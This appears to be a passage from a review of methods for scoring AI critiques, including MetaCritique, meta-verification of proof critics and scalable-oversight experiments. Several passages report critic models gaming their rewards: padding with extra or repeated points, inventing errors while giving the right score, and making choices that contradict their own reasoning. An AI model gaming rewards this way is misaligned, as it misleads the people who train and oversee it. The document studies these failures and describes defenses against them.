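People comparing critiques also care about more than truth and coverage. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), human evaluators could give one of four main reasons for preferring a critique: accuracy, thoroughness, clarity or constructiveness. MetaCritique's precision score roughly corresponds to accuracy, and its recall score to thoroughness. It has no separate measure of clarity or constructiveness, although a helpful suggestion can raise recall if GPT-4 made the same suggestion.

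### The leaderboard

In the last experiment, Sun and colleagues used MetaCritique to rank four critic models and the people who wrote Shepherd's critiques. Grading 100 critiques from one critic cost about $50.

| Critic | Average F1 score | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 71.14 | 76.43 | 70.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.72 | 80.79 | 64.27 |
| UltraCM | 67.79 | 73.64 | 66.77 |
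| Human | 64.02 | 83.19 | 60.65 |
| SelFee | 54.22 | 69.56 | 51.05 |

Auto-J, UltraCM and SelFee, all small open models, had lower precision than GPT-3.5 and the human writers. Sun and colleagues concluded that developers of open critics should pay more attention to factual accuracy. The table is best read as a record of critics from around 2023, since far stronger models have replaced the models in it.

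Four of MetaCritique's six authors also worked on Auto-J, the model that ranked first. Nothing in the paper suggests that they favored it, but the ranking would be more convincing if another group had produced it.

MetaCritique calculates an F1 score for each critique and then takes the average, so the F1 column isn't the harmonic mean of the other two columns. For human critiques, that harmonic mean would be 70.2, but the table gives 64.02. For example, if two critiques have perfect precision, but one has a recall of 1 and the other has a recall of 0, their average precision is 1 and their average recall is 0.5. The harmonic mean of those averages is 0.67, but the critiques' F1 scores are 1 and 0, which average 0.5.

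Averaging this way penalizes a critic that sometimes misses everything in the reference critique, which seems reasonable. It also affects the ranking. The harmonic means of average precision and average recall would put human critiques level with UltraCM, at about 70 each, but the published F1 scores put human critiques almost four points behind.

Human critiques rank below three of the models mainly because of recall, in large part because they are short. A critique with three claims has trouble covering a reference critique with seven, and a person who points out the decisive error and stops loses recall for every further suggestion GPT-4 made in the reference. According to the gold labels, human critiques covered about 3.4 of the 7 reference AIUs on average and model critiques about 3.7, although the human critiques made fewer than half as many claims. GPT-4's instructions for the reference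 critique asked for both critical comments and helpful suggestions, and the models had the advantage of almost the same instructions.

GPT-4's labels also seem to have been too generous. Human critiques have an average recall of 60.65 on the leaderboard but 50.97 in the gold scores. If both figures describe the same 100 critiques, as they appear to, GPT-4 gave them almost ten points more recall than the human labelers did. The correlation test could not detect this, because adding the same amount to every score does not change a correlation.

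Such generosity would not affect the ranking if every critic benefited equally. But Sun and colleagues report gold scores for the model critiques only as a group, so readers can't tell from the paper whether some models benefited more than others. The human critiques and the mixed group of model critiques have the same average gold F1 score, 58.2.

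## Judging critiques without a trusted reference

MetaCritique uses GPT-4 to write the reference answer, write the reference critique and label the claims, so a gap in GPT-4's knowledge can affect every part of the score. Suppose a proof contains a subtle mistake that GPT-4 does not notice. One critic points out the mistake, and another calls the proof correct. GPT-4's references will probably treat the proof as correct, so the critic that found the mistake is likely to lose precision and recall and get the lower score. GPT-4 apparently made this kind of mistake when it rated one of Shepherd's critiques directly.

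Sun and colleagues' raters, who scored GPT-4's references highly, could look things up online. On the harder tasks that scalable oversight is meant for, references are more likely to be bad, and people may not notice when they are. A stronger model could write better references, but developers grading their newest models would still have nothing better than those models to grade them with.

Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that it is very hard for a reference critique to cover creative tasks fully, because a question with many good answers also has many good ways to improve a poor one. If GPT-4's reference critique suggests a stronger ending for a short story, a critique that sensibly recommends cutting the first page may get no recall for that suggestion.

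*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) built a set of human reference critiques for creative writing. Three people annotated each of 350 samples, and the paper kept only the 207 on which they agreed. This filtering makes the references more trustworthy, but it probably also removes many cases where good critics would say different things.

### How much a reference helps

In CriticEval, Lan and colleagues measured how much a good reference helps a rater judge critiques. Three experts rated critiques written by four language models on nine kinds of task, from translation to coding. Language models then scored the critiques with and without a reference critique, which GPT-4-turbo had drafted and human experts had corrected. The table shows how well each model's scores matched the human scores, measured by Spearman correlation multiplied by 100. This correlation compares only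 the order of the scores.

| Model rating the critiques | With a reference critique | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 66.18 | 47.26 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 38.97 | 22.35 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 36.88 | 19.88 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17.28 | 16.38 |

People averaged 79.03, so GPT-4-turbo fell well short of them even with a reference. The reference hardly helped GPT-3.5-turbo, perhaps because the model was too weak to use it. All these models are now obsolete, but the comparison is still valuable because the human ratings, unlike the gold scores, did not come from MetaCritique's formula.

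It supports using references more than MetaCritique's particular procedure, because GPT-4-turbo gave each critique a single rating without splitting it into claims. Lan and colleagues also caution that MetaCritique's results may not extend to other tasks and types of critique.

### Training critics to match human critiques

People can write the reference critiques instead of GPT-4. Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) tried this in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, with models that compare two answers, critique both and choose the better one. Developers usually reward such a model only for choosing correctly, but with two options it can often do so by guessing. Even when the models chose correctly, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had little in common with the human ones.

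Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for overlap with a human critique. GPT-5-mini extracts the core points of both critiques, excluding nitpicks, and computes an F1 score. The critic gets the extra reward if the score is above 0.5 and its choice is correct.

This resembles MetaCritique's score, except that precision here counts points that also appear in the human critique rather than claims that are true. A true observation that the human critic left out would therefore lower the score. Wang and colleagues did not test MetaCritique, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

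Before training, MetaCritique labeled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and checked how often different graders gave the same verdict. A grader either judged the critique directly or compared it with a human critique.

| Grader | Judging directly | F1 on all points | F1 on core points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 76% | 73% |

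GPT-4o-mini with a human critique to compare against did as well as the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. But the sample is small, and the difference between 73% and 92% is only nine critiques. If the labelers had read the human critiques first, that would also favor the graders that measured overlap with them.

A score that works well for grading can still fail in training, because the critic learns to do whatever raises the score. Wang and colleagues first rewarded the critic for recall alone, and it learned to make far too many points. Its reward rose while its benchmark performance fell.

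The F1 score worked for longer, but late in training the critic began to repeat identical points, its responses became extremely long, and it chose the better answer less often. If the grader counts every copy of a matching point, repetition raises precision, much as padding does in MetaCritique. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the grader to check for repetition first.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, from another team at Alibaba, describes a stricter defense. Its researchers split the human critique into separate reasons and let each of the model's reasons match only one of them, so a single broad remark cannot get credit for several. The training reward is also higher when the matching reasons come first in the list. Rewarding the reasons alone led the model to make choices that contradicted its own reasoning, so the researchers multiply the reward for the reasons by 1 if the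 choice is correct and by 0 if it is not.

They also found that even the best of 19 models gave only about 40% of the reasons that people gave. The models could list only five reasons, and some of the reasons they gave that people didn't may have been good. Still, a reference critique from a single model, like the one GPT-4 writes for MetaCritique, could leave out much of what people would mention.

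Human critiques are expensive, and Wang and colleagues had them for only about 36,000 of their 164,000 training examples. For the rest, they trained another model to predict the reward from the question, the two answers and the critique. A fixed version of this model became less accurate as the critic's writing changed, so they kept retraining it on the examples that had human critiques.

With both kinds of reward, a 7-billion-parameter critic's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The benchmarks measure how often the critic chooses the better answer, so the gain is only indirect evidence of better critiques. Wang and colleagues warn that the method may not carry over to open-ended tasks that have neither human critiques nor any other ground truth.

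### Checking whether reported errors are real

For mathematical proofs, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic that needs no reference solution. The critic, which these researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek call a verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists the errors it finds, and scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first its training reward was

R_format × R_score

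R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. R_score is 1 minus the difference between the verifier's score and an expert's.

This reward ignores the verifier's list of errors. If an expert and the verifier both gave a flawed proof 0.5, the verifier earned the full reward even if it had invented every error on its list.

Shao and colleagues fixed this with meta-verification, which checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the verdict. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used these grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to grade others. The verifier's reward became

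R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. A verifier that gives the right score for invented reasons can now earn nothing, because a grade of 0 makes the whole product 0.

The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the grades came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it. Some of the increase may therefore come from analyses that get higher grades without being more accurate. New grades from experts would be better evidence.

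Meta-verification resembles MetaCritique's precision, since both check whether a critic's claims are true. It also checks whether the errors justify the verdict, so it could catch a critic who calls a whole proof worthless because of two trivial slips. But it has no equivalent of recall, because it checks only the errors that the verifier reports.

Shao and colleagues generate many analyses of each proof to find errors that a single analysis would miss. When an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and they keep the analysis if most of the checks support it. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. On the hardest competition problems, they ran 64 analyses of each proof and looked for a proof that passed all of them.

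If each analysis had an independent 5% chance of spotting an error, all 64 would miss it only about 4% of the time. But if the model cannot recognize that kind of error, 64 analyses are no better than one.

### A test against known errors

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested critics on 888 proofs of university-level theorems. Language models had written the proofs, and experts had marked the errors in them. Each critic had to decide whether a proof was valid and explain why. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then compared the explanation with the experts' notes. The table shows the results for four of the eleven critics.

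| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

Stronger models have come out since, and the researchers deliberately chose proofs that were hard to judge, but the last two columns still show the problem that meta-verification addresses. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but its explanation was not valid for about a quarter of those rejections.

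The results for gpt-oss-120b are the most relevant to MetaCritique. As a critic, it rejected less than a third of the invalid proofs for sound reasons. When it was given the experts' notes and graded the critics' explanations, it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The two tasks and measures differ, but a weak critic can evidently be a good grader when it has a trustworthy reference.

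Kong and colleagues also trained their own critic and tested it on 94 proofs not used in training. Rewarding it for sound explanations as well as correct verdicts raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%. The sample is small, but experts labeled the proofs, so this is more independent evidence for DeepSeek's idea than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96.

A later version accepted a proof only if eight separate analyses all accepted it. This raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. Generating several analyses seems worthwhile, at least when accepting a bad proof is the worse mistake.

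### Is a critique easier to judge than to write?

Shao and colleagues consider it easier to check a reported error than to find one, based on their experience of labeling proofs, but they give no figures for the comparison. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* reports experiments on the question with 32 graduates, using 64 multiple-choice questions for each of five tasks. Some participants answered a question alone. Others saw two answers, critiqued them and then gave their own answer. Still others saw two answers and two critiques, and critiqued the critiques before answering.

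The table shows how often they answered correctly. The last column gives the result of a majority vote among critiques, which takes about the same total effort as a critique of critiques.

| Task | Answering | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GAOKAO, China's college entrance exam) | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading (GAOKAO) | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
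| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |

Accuracy rose at every step, most clearly in mathematics. But people who critique critiques have four other people's work to draw on, so they should do better even if the task is no easier. Comparing their accuracy with the vote accounts for much of this, and most of the advantage over a single critique then disappears. On three of the tasks, the remaining advantage is about one percentage point or less, which is smaller than the 1.6 points a single question is worth. The experiment also measures whether people answer the original question correctly, not whether they can tell a good critique from a bad one.

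The researchers then had people judge AI models' work on mathematics and English questions that the models answered better than the participants did. In mathematics, people were 43.8% accurate alone, 68.8% when they critiqued answers from Qwen2.5-72B, and 70.3% when they critiqued the model's critiques, which were themselves 61.7% accurate. In English, moving from critiquing the model's answers to critiquing its critiques lowered people's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.1%. Adding a further level of critique beyond that made people less accurate in three of the four combinations of model and subject.

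AI critics gained much less, and in most settings they struggled to improve on their original answers by writing critiques or critiques of critiques. The researchers looked more closely at two small models, Gemma2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, on questions that each usually got wrong. Critiquing helped, but critiquing the critiques added less than one point on a mathematics benchmark and lowered accuracy on two others. When both answers it was given were wrong, Qwen2.5 14B found the right answer only 1.1% of the time.

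CriticEval seems to contradict the idea that critiques are easier to judge. Lan and colleagues had models score answers and, separately, critiques, then compared both sets of scores with human scores. The average correlation was 35.75 for answers and only 22.97 for critiques, even though the models were given a reference critique when scoring critiques. For GPT-4-turbo, the strongest model, the correlations were almost equal, at 63.54 and 62.90.

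The correlations depended heavily on the type of task. On translation, chat, question answering, summarization and harmlessness, the average correlation was 27.3 for answers and 3.1 for critiques. On mathematics and coding, it was higher for critiques, at 23.1, than for answers, at 18.5. That is consistent with DeepSeek's experience with proofs, although the reference critiques may account for the difference.

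The content of the critique probably matters too. A judge knows where to look when the critic reports an error, but not when it finds nothing wrong. Without a reference, a judge has to solve the question to check the Vicuna critique's claim that Kevin is the correct answer.

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty with AI agents, which work through long tasks step by step. They had AI critics flag mistaken steps in customer service and coding tasks, and three data scientists reviewed the flags. The strongest critic located the error correctly about 88% of the time, but got both the location and the explanation right only about 65% of the time. The reviewers did not check tasks with no flags, because they would have had to search for the errors themselves, and reviewing each flagged task already took them 20 to 30 minutes.
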